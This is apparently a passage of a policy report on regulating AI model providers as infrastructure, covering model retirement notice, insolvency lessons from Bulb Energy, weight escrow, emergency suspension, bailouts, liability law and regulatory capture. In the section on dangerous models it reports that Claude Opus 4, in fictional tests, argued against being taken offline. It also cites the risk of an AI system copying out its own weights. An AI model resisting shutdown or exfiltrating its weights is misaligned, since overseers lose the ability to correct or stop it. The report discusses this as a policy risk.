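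The FCC considers five factors: the cost to the carrier of continuing, the need for the service in general, the need for the particular facilities, any higher charges for alternatives, and whether adequate alternatives exist. The last factor matters most for AI, where it is also harder to judge. A replacement telephone line usually works on the first day, so 31 days may be enough, but a replacement model may make mistakes that the hospital has not learned to catch, even if it is better on average.

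The FCC rarely refuses permission. Since 2013 it has received about 12 applications a year from dominant carriers, and only about 10 percent drew objections. It took three off the automatic timetable and later granted all three. Anthropic retired eight models in the first eleven months of 2026, and OpenAI lists more than thirty retirements between December 2026 and April 2027. A regulator that had to approve every retirement would probably approve nearly all of them without much scrutiny, so a fixed notice period would help customers more.

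Some details of the telephone process are still worth copying. A carrier that replaces old technology must describe the alternatives and any difference in price. A reseller whose wholesale supplier withdraws a service must tell its own customers as soon as practicable. A similar rule for AI resellers would protect a clinic that uses a model through another company's software and never receives the developer's email announcing the model's withdrawal.

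### Leaving a market

Requiring permission makes more sense when a provider leaves a country or industry altogether, because this should happen much less often than a retirement and customers cannot simply move to the provider's next model. Halden might leave Britain because it dislikes being designated, much as Central Union closed exchanges after Indiana capped its prices.

A regulator could use the FCC's five factors to set the exit date, up to a fixed limit such as eighteen months. Until then, Halden could serve only its existing customers, which the FCC calls "grandfathering" a service. Halden should not have to operate at a loss indefinitely. If the four British banks had tested replacements ready, the regulator could let Halden leave much sooner.

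### Insolvency: the case of Bulb

A notice period does little for users if the provider can't pay for its servers. British energy law protects the customers of a failed supplier in two ways. The regulator, Ofgem, usually appoints a supplier of last resort to take them over. Ofgem's *Last Resort Supply Payment claims minded-to positions 2025* explains that the new supplier can seek to recover its extra costs, which encourages companies to volunteer. If no suitable company is available, a court can put the failed supplier into special administration. Administrators then keep it running until they can sell it or transfer its customers.

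Between July 2021 and May 2022, 29 energy suppliers failed as wholesale prices became volatile. Most went through the last-resort process, but Bulb, the largest, had about 1.5 million customers and entered special administration on 24 November 2021. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023), supply continued without significant disruption, but the administrators needed enormous amounts of public money. By January 2023 the estimated gross cost was £3.02 billion:

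- £1.09 billion to run the company in administration
- £1.22 billion to complete the transfer to a buyer
- £0.71 billion for energy after the transfer

The administrators' advisers contacted 77 possible buyers and received one final bid, from Octopus Energy. Octopus paid £113 million for the customers, who moved to a new company on 20 December 2022, nearly thirteen months after the failure.

Taxpayers eventually recovered more than 99 percent of the money, with about £6.1 million still outstanding, according to an official estimate reported by Utility Week. Octopus made its last repayment on 30 September 2024, according to Energy Live News' *UK Government secures £1.5bn profit from Octopus-Bulb deal*, although the £1.5bn profit in the headline is Octopus's own claim. By comparison, the 28 suppliers that failed before Bulb cost an estimated £2.7 billion, according to Clifton Brown's *PAC concerned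 that not all of those who need energy bill support*.

The recovery was partly due to luck. The government told the administrators to buy energy a day ahead, although Ofgem had recommended fixing at least some prices in advance. Prices later fell, and the decision saved an estimated £240.7 million. In November 2022, official forecasters had expected a gross cost of £6.49 billion. Bulb is evidence that special administration can keep a service running, but we can't conclude from it that doing so will reliably be cheap.

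### What the administrator of a model provider would need

A supplier of last resort works well for electricity because the power is the same whichever company supplies it. If an official moved a bank from Halden's model to OpenAI's overnight, the bank would get different fraud decisions. A supplier of last resort would suit the 450 European banks that can switch within a day, but the other 150 need someone to keep Halden's own model running.

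| Need | What could go wrong | Rule to make in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Computing contracts | The cloud company cuts off a customer that has stopped paying | The host must continue as long as the administrator pays for new use |
| Staff | Engineers leave for competitors within weeks | The administrator may pay them to stay before it repays old debts |
| Weights and software | A lender claims the weights and sells them | Any transfer needs the supervisor's approval |
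| Security | Monitoring lapses or former staff keep their access | The administrator must protect the security budget and cancel unneeded access |
| Cash | Customers leave faster than costs fall | The provider holds a reserve, and any public loan is repaid first |

The administrator of an insolvent AI provider would have one advantage over Bulb's, because much of the provider's spending could stop without interrupting the service. Suppose Halden spends $400 million a month: $250 million on training new models, $120 million on answering requests, and $30 million on the staff and security the service needs. Stopping the training immediately would cut spending to $150 million a month. Over thirteen months, the length of Bulb's administration, that comes to $1.95 billion before any income from customers.

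If critical uses make up a tenth of requests, serving only those would cost $42 million a month, including the $30 million for staff and security, or about $550 million over thirteen months. But the administrator should keep any other customers who pay more than it costs to serve them. A reserve of $252 million would cover six months of critical service, long enough for the hospital to validate a replacement.

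### Weight escrow

Software buyers sometimes protect themselves through escrow, in which a custodian holds a copy of the program and releases it if the supplier fails. A custodian could hold a model's weights on the same terms. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights does not clearly cover insolvency, because the promise lasts only as long as the company, which insolvency may end.

To restore the service, a new operator would need not just the weights but also the software that runs them, the default settings and built-in instructions, the safety filters, and enough suitable chips. The custodian should therefore restore the whole service once a year and compare its answers with the original's on customers' own test cases.

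Every additional copy of the weights is another that could be stolen. If two separately stored copies each have a 1 percent chance of theft in a year, the chance of at least one being stolen is nearly 2 percent. Encryption would reduce the risk in storage, particularly if no single person or company held the whole key. It would not protect the weights once they were released to a new operator, who could remove safeguards or sell another copy.

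Escrow may be too risky for some models. In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that if a model has dangerous abilities in areas such as biological weapons or cybersecurity, even its developer might be reckless to keep the weights after shutting it down, because an outsider could steal them or an AI system could copy them out. He thinks Anthropic should break its promise to preserve model weights in such a case. His argument applies even more strongly to escrow, since a custodian may have weaker security than the developer. An escrow rule should therefore exempt models that a regulator considers too dangerous to store elsewhere, and let the developer or regulator have existing copies destroyed.

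For many models, the best custodian would be a company that already runs them. Amazon and Google operate their own platforms for Claude, with their own retirement schedules. If Anthropic failed, they could in principle keep serving the model without creating another copy outside their security systems. They would need a legal right to do this, which a statute could provide by extending a host's licence for, say, twelve months after a developer becomes insolvent. The administrator would still need some of the developer's engineers to fix faults and respond to misuse.

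A developer could also publish a model's weights when it retires the model, as one customer on OpenAI's forum asked the company to do with its Sora 2 video model. Customers could then run the model themselves, but nobody could recall it if it later proved dangerous.

### When the model is the danger

A duty to keep a service running can make it harder to shut the service down when it becomes dangerous. Suppose Halden's engineers discover that attackers can use its model to break into hospital networks. If withdrawing the model without six months' notice would bring fines and lawsuits, the company's lawyers may want proof of the danger before anyone shuts it down, and the attacks could continue in the meantime.

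A model's own behaviour may also make it harder to shut down. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced being taken offline, and that its aversion to shutdown led to "concerning misaligned behaviors" when it had no other options. Legal obstacles to shutdown would do the most harm if the model were also resisting shutdown.

A broad safety exception could let a provider avoid its notice period by calling an unprofitable model dangerous. OpenAI's safety exception, for example, does not mention outside review.

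The FCC's emergency procedure offers a useful starting point. When events beyond a carrier's control interrupt its service, the carrier can report the interruption afterwards. It then has authority to stay offline for 60 days unless the FCC objects within 15 days of the report, and it can ask for more time if it shows what it has done to restore service. An exception for AI could use a similar timetable:

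1. A provider may suspend all or part of a model immediately, without permission, if it reasonably believes that continued service could cause serious harm.
2. It must tell the regulator and its critical customers at once, and give the regulator written reasons within three days. It may withhold details from customers if they would help an attacker.
3. The regulator must review the decision within 15 days. It may order the provider to resume service only if it finds no serious danger.
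4. The provider owes no fines or damages for a suspension in good faith, even if the danger turns out to be smaller than it feared. It can be fined for using safety as a pretext.
5. After 60 days, the provider must restore the service, justify a longer suspension, or retire the model and help its customers move.
6. Every customer with a critical use must keep a tested fallback that works without the model.

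If the government orders a suspension, it should also have to give reasons and accept a review of the order. Anthropic's customers had neither protection when the Commerce Department made the company suspend its newest models in June 2026.

The fallback requirement makes the rest of the exception tolerable. If Halden suspends its model by mistake, a hospital whose staff can still work from the original notes will lose time, but few patients should come to harm. The fallback has to last much longer than one for an ordinary outage. Halden's four British banks would need theirs for three weeks and the hospital would need its own for six months, so none of them could rely on staff working overtime.

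### Public backstops

If a provider becomes important enough, its lenders may expect the government to rescue it, which makes risky projects easier to finance. Suppose Halden wants to borrow $10 billion for new data centres that have an even chance of being worth $16 billion or $2 billion. On average they would be worth $9 billion, less than they cost. Without a rescue, lenders would recover only $2 billion if the project failed, so they would need $18 billion if it succeeded to break even on average. The data centres would be worth at most $16 billion, so lenders would refuse. If they expect the government to repay them in full, they will lend. Halden's shareholders keep the gain if the project succeeds, and the public pays $8 billion if it fails.

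OpenAI has made conflicting statements about whether it wants such support. The People United's *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign letter, says that the company's finance chief called for a federal "backstop" for data centre debt and that OpenAI asked the White House for loans and tax credits. The finance chief, Sarah Friar, made the remark in November 2025 but soon withdrew the word, and Sam Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, said there would be no federal bailout because other developers would take a failed company's place. His argument would hold for customers who can switch quickly, but Halden's 150 European banks can't.

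*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, July 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that Altman had suggested that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to American sovereign funds. The People United quotes President Trump as calling such stakes "a beautiful thing". The public would share in the profits, but a government that owned part of a developer would also lose money if it let that developer fail.

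Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asks Democrats to rule out public funds for the industry under any circumstances. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for rescue. The campaigners are right that a promise to save the companies would encourage reckless borrowing. But a ban that also covered loans to an administrator would leave the hospital without a service, and a government might well break the ban once large banks began holding payments.

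A more credible policy would fund the service and let the company's investors take the losses. Any public loan should go only to the administrator, who would repay it before paying the company's earlier lenders. After Bulb's sale, Octopus could not take dividends from the separate business that held Bulb's customers until it had repaid the public money, and the government could recover any shortfall through energy bills. For AI, a levy on the other large providers could cover the shortfall. Regulators can also make failures less likely by requiring companies to hold more capital. Ofgem's *Supplier Financial Resilience Report 2026* found that British energy suppliers' combined capital was well above the required minimum in 2025–26.

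## Checking the side effects: liability, investment and market entry

A statute that requires Halden to keep its model running could weaken some people's legal claims when the model fails. Courts limited the damages that American telegraph and electricity companies owed, partly because those companies served the whole public. New duties can also change how much a company invests and who can afford to compete with it.

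### A $31,095 mistake

In September 1917, the Barcelona office of the cotton firm Esteve Brothers cabled its New Orleans branch to sell 200 bales. Western Union delivered an order to sell 2,000. The firm lost $31,095 and sued. Western Union's terms, which Esteve Brothers had never agreed to, limited its liability for an ordinary message to its own share of the fee, $4.65.

Two lower courts awarded the full loss, but in *Western Union Telegraph Company v. Esteve Brothers & Company* (1921) the U.S. Supreme Court reversed them. Justice Brandeis explained that the limit had once been a contract term, which bound only senders who accepted it. The 1910 Act that brought telegraph companies under federal regulation also barred them from giving any customer an undue preference. The limit therefore became part of the lawful rate, "a matter of law by which a uniform liability was imposed". If Esteve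 Brothers had recovered its whole loss after paying the cheap rate, it would have received protection that other senders at that rate did not have.

A sender could pay a quarter more to have the message repeated back for checking. This raised the liability limit to fifty times the extra charge, or about $58 on Western Union's share of this fee.

Some customers lost rights they had held under state law. Mississippi's courts had refused to let a telegraph company limit its liability for its own negligence, but in *Postal Telegraph-Cable v. Warren-Godwin Lumber* (1919) the U.S. Supreme Court held that the 1910 Act displaced that rule for interstate messages.

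Under the filed-rate doctrine, a regulated company that has lawfully set its rates and terms, usually in a document called a tariff, cannot give one customer a better deal, and courts will not enforce a promise to do so. In the 1990s a reseller named Central Office Telephone claimed that AT&T had promised it faster installation and better billing than the tariff provided. A jury awarded it $13 million, which the judge reduced to $1.154 million. In *American Telephone and Telegraph Company v. Central Office Telephone, Inc* (1998), the Supreme Court reversed the award, even though the jury had found wilful misconduct. The Court held that the Communications Act's clause preserving other legal remedies covers only rights consistent with the tariff.

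An AI statute could revive this problem even if it didn't require anyone to file a tariff. Western Union did not have to file its rates, and Brandeis based his decision on the company's duty to treat customers equally. A model provider with a similar duty could argue that compensating one customer for an outage would favour that customer over the rest. The argument would be weaker in a market where customers negotiate their own contracts, and Congress could rule it out by adding a sentence to the statute.

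### The tenant on the stairs

On 13 July 1977, Con Edison's system failed and most of New York City lost power for 25 hours. Julius Strauss, aged 77, had no running water in his Queens apartment because electric pumps supplied it. On the second day he went to the basement for water, fell on the dark stairs and was injured. He paid Con Edison for the electricity in his apartment, but his landlord paid for the lighting on the stairs.

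In another case over the same blackout, a jury had already found Con Edison grossly negligent, partly because an employee had not followed instructions to shed load after lightning struck. The state's highest court still rejected Strauss's claim against the utility in *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co* (1985). It held that Con Edison owed him no duty on the stairs, because courts must keep liability "to a controllable degree" when a failure affects millions of people. The court cited an earlier case in which factory workers could not recover a day's lost pay from the utility after an explosion cut off the plant's power.

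Gibbons had dissented when a lower appeals court heard *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co*. He argued that the tenants of a building form a limited and known group, and that the size of the blackout should not decide whether one of them had a claim. He also found it odd that the utility would owe Strauss a duty inside his apartment but not one step outside the door. His argument seems right for physical injuries, but the majority's concern is more persuasive for lost wages and lost business, which can spread from one company to another without any obvious limit. New York courts have nevertheless kept to the majority's rule. New York Appellate Digest's *Electricity-Supplier (Con Edison) Did Not Owe a Duty of Care* describes a later case in which a shareholder in a cooperative building lost in the same way.

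The decision did not depend on a tariff, so a court could apply its reasoning to a model provider even without reclassification. A formal finding that millions of people depend on the provider would make it easier for a court to do so. A patient injured because a hospital's model went down would be in Strauss's position, since the hospital holds the contract with the provider. The patient could still sue the hospital, as Strauss sued his landlord.

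### The move to treat AI as a product

Some lawyers propose infrastructure duties for AI, while others are extending product liability to it. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died. She alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had encouraged him to take his own life, and argued for strict liability, under which a company must pay for harm from a defective product even if it was not negligent.

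In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. The ruling was preliminary and does not bind other courts, so eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* gives it too much weight in treating it as establishing that chatbot apps can be products. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle this and several related cases, on undisclosed terms and without admitting liability (Fortune, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case before any jury decided whether the chatbot was defective, and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case.

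The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, defines software as a product, including AI systems that run on the provider's own servers. An injured person does not have to prove negligence, and the company cannot exclude its liability by contract. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

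Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless it is used only for work, and for the loss or corruption of data that is never used for work. A bank could not claim for lost business, and a model that is merely offline will rarely count as defective.

The directive also classifies electricity as a product, although European governments regulate electricity distributors as infrastructure. A legislature can likewise impose infrastructure duties on a model provider while keeping it liable for defects.

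### Claims to preserve

*Central Office Telephone* suggests that a general clause preserving "other remedies" would be too weak. A reclassification statute should name the claims it preserves.

| Claim | How reclassification could weaken it | What to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Injury from a defective model | The provider argues that it sells a regulated service, not a product | Product liability, whatever the regulatory category |
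| Injury to someone without a contract | A court follows *Strauss* | Negligence claims for physical injury |
| Broken promise to a customer | The provider calls the promise an unlawful preference | Contracts that promise more than the legal minimum |
| Deception | The provider says its published terms replace consumer law | Consumer protection and fraud claims |
| Reckless or deliberate failure | Published terms cap the damages | Liability without that cap |

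The statute should add that paying damages is never unlawful discrimination. It could reasonably let contracts cap liability for purely financial losses from an outage. An outage that cost two million small businesses $500 each would cause $1 billion in losses, and a provider facing that risk might refuse to serve small businesses. Even with a cap, a regulator could fine the provider for breaking its resilience duties.

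Protection for a provider that suspends a dangerous model in good faith should cover only claims about the loss of service. Anyone the model injured before the suspension should still be able to bring a product liability claim.

### Does equal treatment reduce investment?

Broadband offers the best evidence on this, because many countries have adopted net neutrality rules, which stop network owners from favouring some internet traffic over the rest. The main studies disagree.

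*Net neutrality and high-speed broadband networks* (Briglauer, Cambini and colleagues, 2022) examines whether new fibre connections changed after countries adopted net neutrality rules, using data from 32 OECD countries from 2000 to 2021. Its model accounts for lasting differences between countries, events that affected all countries in the same year, and conditions such as competition and interest rates. The paper finds that the rules reduced new fibre connections by about 22 to 25 percent after a one-year delay.

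That is a large effect, but the evidence for it is uncertain. The delayed effect is statistically significant at the 5 percent level according to the paper's text, but only at the looser 10 percent level according to its results table. The estimates for the year of adoption and for the first announcement were not significant. Only Australia and New Zealand never adopted such rules, and both governments put public money into national broadband networks at the time, so comparisons with them may partly reflect public spending. Briglauer and colleagues also acknowledge that the percentages look large partly because countries started with almost no fibre.

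A second test allowed for the possibility that investment had influenced the rules. It used each country's politics, public spending and neighbours' rules to predict whether it would have net neutrality. The estimated effect was even larger. But governments also subsidise fibre directly, so public spending is a doubtful way to isolate the effect of the rules.

*Testing the economics of the net neutrality debate* (Hooton, 2019) compared American telecommunications companies with companies in other industries from 2009 to 2018. It found no significant change in investment after the FCC's orders of 2010 and 2015. For the 2015 order, it estimated a fall of $4.4 million per company per quarter, compared with an average of $61.5 million.

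The margin of error is much larger than the estimate. The standard error is $47.9 million, so the 95 percent range runs from a fall of about $98 million to a rise of about $90 million, which is consistent with either a collapse in investment or a doubling of it. One reason is that only 270 of the 8,913 observations came from telecommunications companies. Hooton also measured capital spending that companies had incurred but not yet paid for, which leaves out anything they bought and paid for within the quarter. He could not separate spending on networks from spending on other assets, such as office buildings.

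Many of the people arguing about these results have a stake in them. The Phoenix Center, a think tank critical of the rules, notes that Hooton was chief economist of the Internet Association, a trade group that supported them. Brogan (2019) called the study's flaws fatal in *Study Fails to Show Utility Regulation Does Not Affect Broadband Investment*, written for the broadband companies' trade group. The Phoenix Center's George Ford estimated that telecommunications investment from 2011 to 2015 was 20 to 30 percent below expectations, according to the Benton Institute's *Net Neutrality, Reclassification and Investment*. FCC staff later said that a negative result Ford had found disappeared when the government revised its data, but the Phoenix Center disputes this.

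Hooton reports that the broadband companies' own investment totals fell from $78 billion in 2014 to $74.8 billion in 2016, or about 4 percent. This makes a very large effect from the 2015 order less likely, though it doesn't show what the companies would have spent without it. In a filing supporting the FCC's plan to restore the telecommunications category, Free Press (2024) found that no internet provider had mentioned Title II or net neutrality on its full-year 2023 investor calls.

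The broadband results are only a rough guide to AI. Strict net neutrality prevents a network from charging websites for priority, which removes income it might have invested. The equal treatment duty proposed for AI would let providers charge more for faster service, so it would probably cost them less. Resilience duties could raise investment because they require spare capacity, though some of that money might otherwise have gone into better models. Designated providers should report their spending on computing before and after the duties begin, which would give researchers better data than Hooton had.

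### What price control can do

Regulators have often set a utility's prices to cover its running costs plus a fair return on its capital. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that this can lead a company to use more capital than it needs. If the regulator allows a return *s* on capital that costs the company *r* to raise, and *s* is higher than *r*, each extra dollar of capital brings an extra profit of *s* − *r*.

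Suppose a regulator allows Halden a 10 percent return and Halden can raise money at 7 percent. Halden can provide the same service in two ways. Leaving out depreciation, the annual figures are:

| | Efficient design | Capital-heavy design |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | $10 billion | $14 billion |
| Running costs | $1 billion | $800 million |
| True cost, with capital at 7% | $1.70 billion | $1.78 billion |
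| What customers pay, with a 10% return | $2.0 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Halden's profit above its cost of capital | $300 million | $420 million |

The second design wastes $80 million a year, but Halden earns $120 million more from it and customers pay for both.

Later economists questioned how often this happens. Regulators usually review prices only every few years, and a company that cuts its costs in between can keep the savings. The incentive also disappears if the allowed return falls below the cost of capital, as it did for some American utilities during the inflation of the 1970s. Léon Courville's 1974 study of power companies found evidence of excess capital, but William Boyes's 1976 study found none. A regulator can avoid much of the problem by capping prices for several years instead of the return, but then the company can profit by lowering quality. That would be a serious risk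 with AI models, whose quality is hard for customers to check.

George Stigler and Claire Friedland examined in 1962 whether regulation lowered electricity prices at all. They compared American states with and without regulatory commissions between 1912 and 1937, allowing for differences in city population, fuel costs, hydropower and income. They found no significant effect on prices.

George Priest objected in 1993 that cities had often regulated electricity companies through their franchises before the states did. Stigler and Friedland may therefore have compared two kinds of regulation, so their result does not prove that price control never works. More worryingly, Gregg Jarrell found in 1978 that the states that created commissions early had started with lower prices and profits than other states, and that both rose afterwards. This suggests that some companies gained from regulation.

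### Compliance costs and capture

Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. This can happen without corruption, because a rule that costs every company the same amount can favour large ones. If audits, exercises and reports cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in sales, but 20 percent for one with $100 million. ICLE makes this argument about AI rules generally, and notes that complying with different state laws multiplies the cost.

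A size threshold protects small developers, but a developer just below it might turn away a hospital to avoid designation. The duties should therefore phase in, starting with outage reports and notice periods. Exercises and reserves should apply only when a provider has many critical customers. The threshold should apply to a whole corporate group, so that a large provider cannot avoid it by splitting itself up.

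The largest developers are already telling governments which rules they want. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares their policy statements. The table shows four of the positions.

| Company | What it proposes |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency that could test frontier models and block dangerous releases; randomly assigned assessors |
| OpenAI | A stronger federal testing centre, with no position on whether it could stop a release; independent audits |
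| Google | An industry-funded body under government supervision; developers certify their own models |
| Meta | No review before release; developers give the government partly trained models and technical staff |

Microsoft's main proposal, from 2023, would license both powerful models and the data centres that train them.

Critics see these proposals as a way to keep newcomers out. An agency that can block a release can delay a start-up's only model, while a large developer keeps earning money from its older ones. A body funded by the industry may listen most to its biggest contributors. Pielemeier and colleagues note pushback from competitors as well as advocates.

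Defenders can answer that the proposals would first restrict the companies that made them, because those companies have the most capable models. Random assignment of assessors, for example, would stop a developer from choosing a lenient one. The companies also disagree with one another. Meta is as large as many of its rivals but opposes review before release, so size alone does not explain what a company asks for.

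Both readings can be true of the same proposal, and a legislature cannot reliably learn a company's motives. It can check whether the proposal exempts small developers, sets a deadline for the regulator's decisions, and lets a rejected newcomer appeal. None of the main positions in the comparison would require a developer to serve customers equally or keep an old model running. The companies were mostly writing about safety, so they may not have left out those duties deliberately, but legislators should not expect the industry to propose them.

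### How airline regulation ended

From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which American airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies wanting to enter the scheduled airline business and approved none. Airlines that flew only within California were outside its control and charged much less than regulated airlines over similar distances.

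In the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, Congress set a date for each of the Civil Aeronautics Board's powers to end. The Board's control of routes ended in 1981 and its control of fares at the start of 1983, and the agency closed at the start of 1985. Without those dates, the Board's supporters could have preserved it by delaying a decision. Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston later estimated that deregulation had lowered fares by roughly a fifth, though mergers eventually left a few airlines with most of the domestic market.

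Congress ended control of airline prices and entry, but safety regulation continued under a separate agency, and so did a duty to maintain service to small towns. These towns kept a guaranteed minimum service for ten years, with subsidies where necessary, and Congress later made the programme permanent. The last airline serving such a town had to give notice before leaving, and the government could make it keep flying, with compensation, until a replacement arrived.

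The 1978 Act also stopped states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. In 2014 the U.S. Supreme Court relied on that provision to reject a customer's claim that Northwest had removed him from its frequent flyer programme in bad faith. ICLE recommends the Act as a model for overriding state AI laws but would preserve general consumer protection. A deregulation statute, like a common carrier statute, can block private claims, so Congress should list the claims it wants to keep in either kind of statute.

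ICLE also recommends expiry dates and regular reviews for AI rules. Expiry dates suit powers over prices and market entry, which could end after five years unless the legislature renews them. They are less suitable for notice periods, because customers plan their migrations around those periods. For Halden, a regulator could review the designation every two years and remove it once critical customers have tested replacements they can switch to in time. Any notice period already running would continue to its end.
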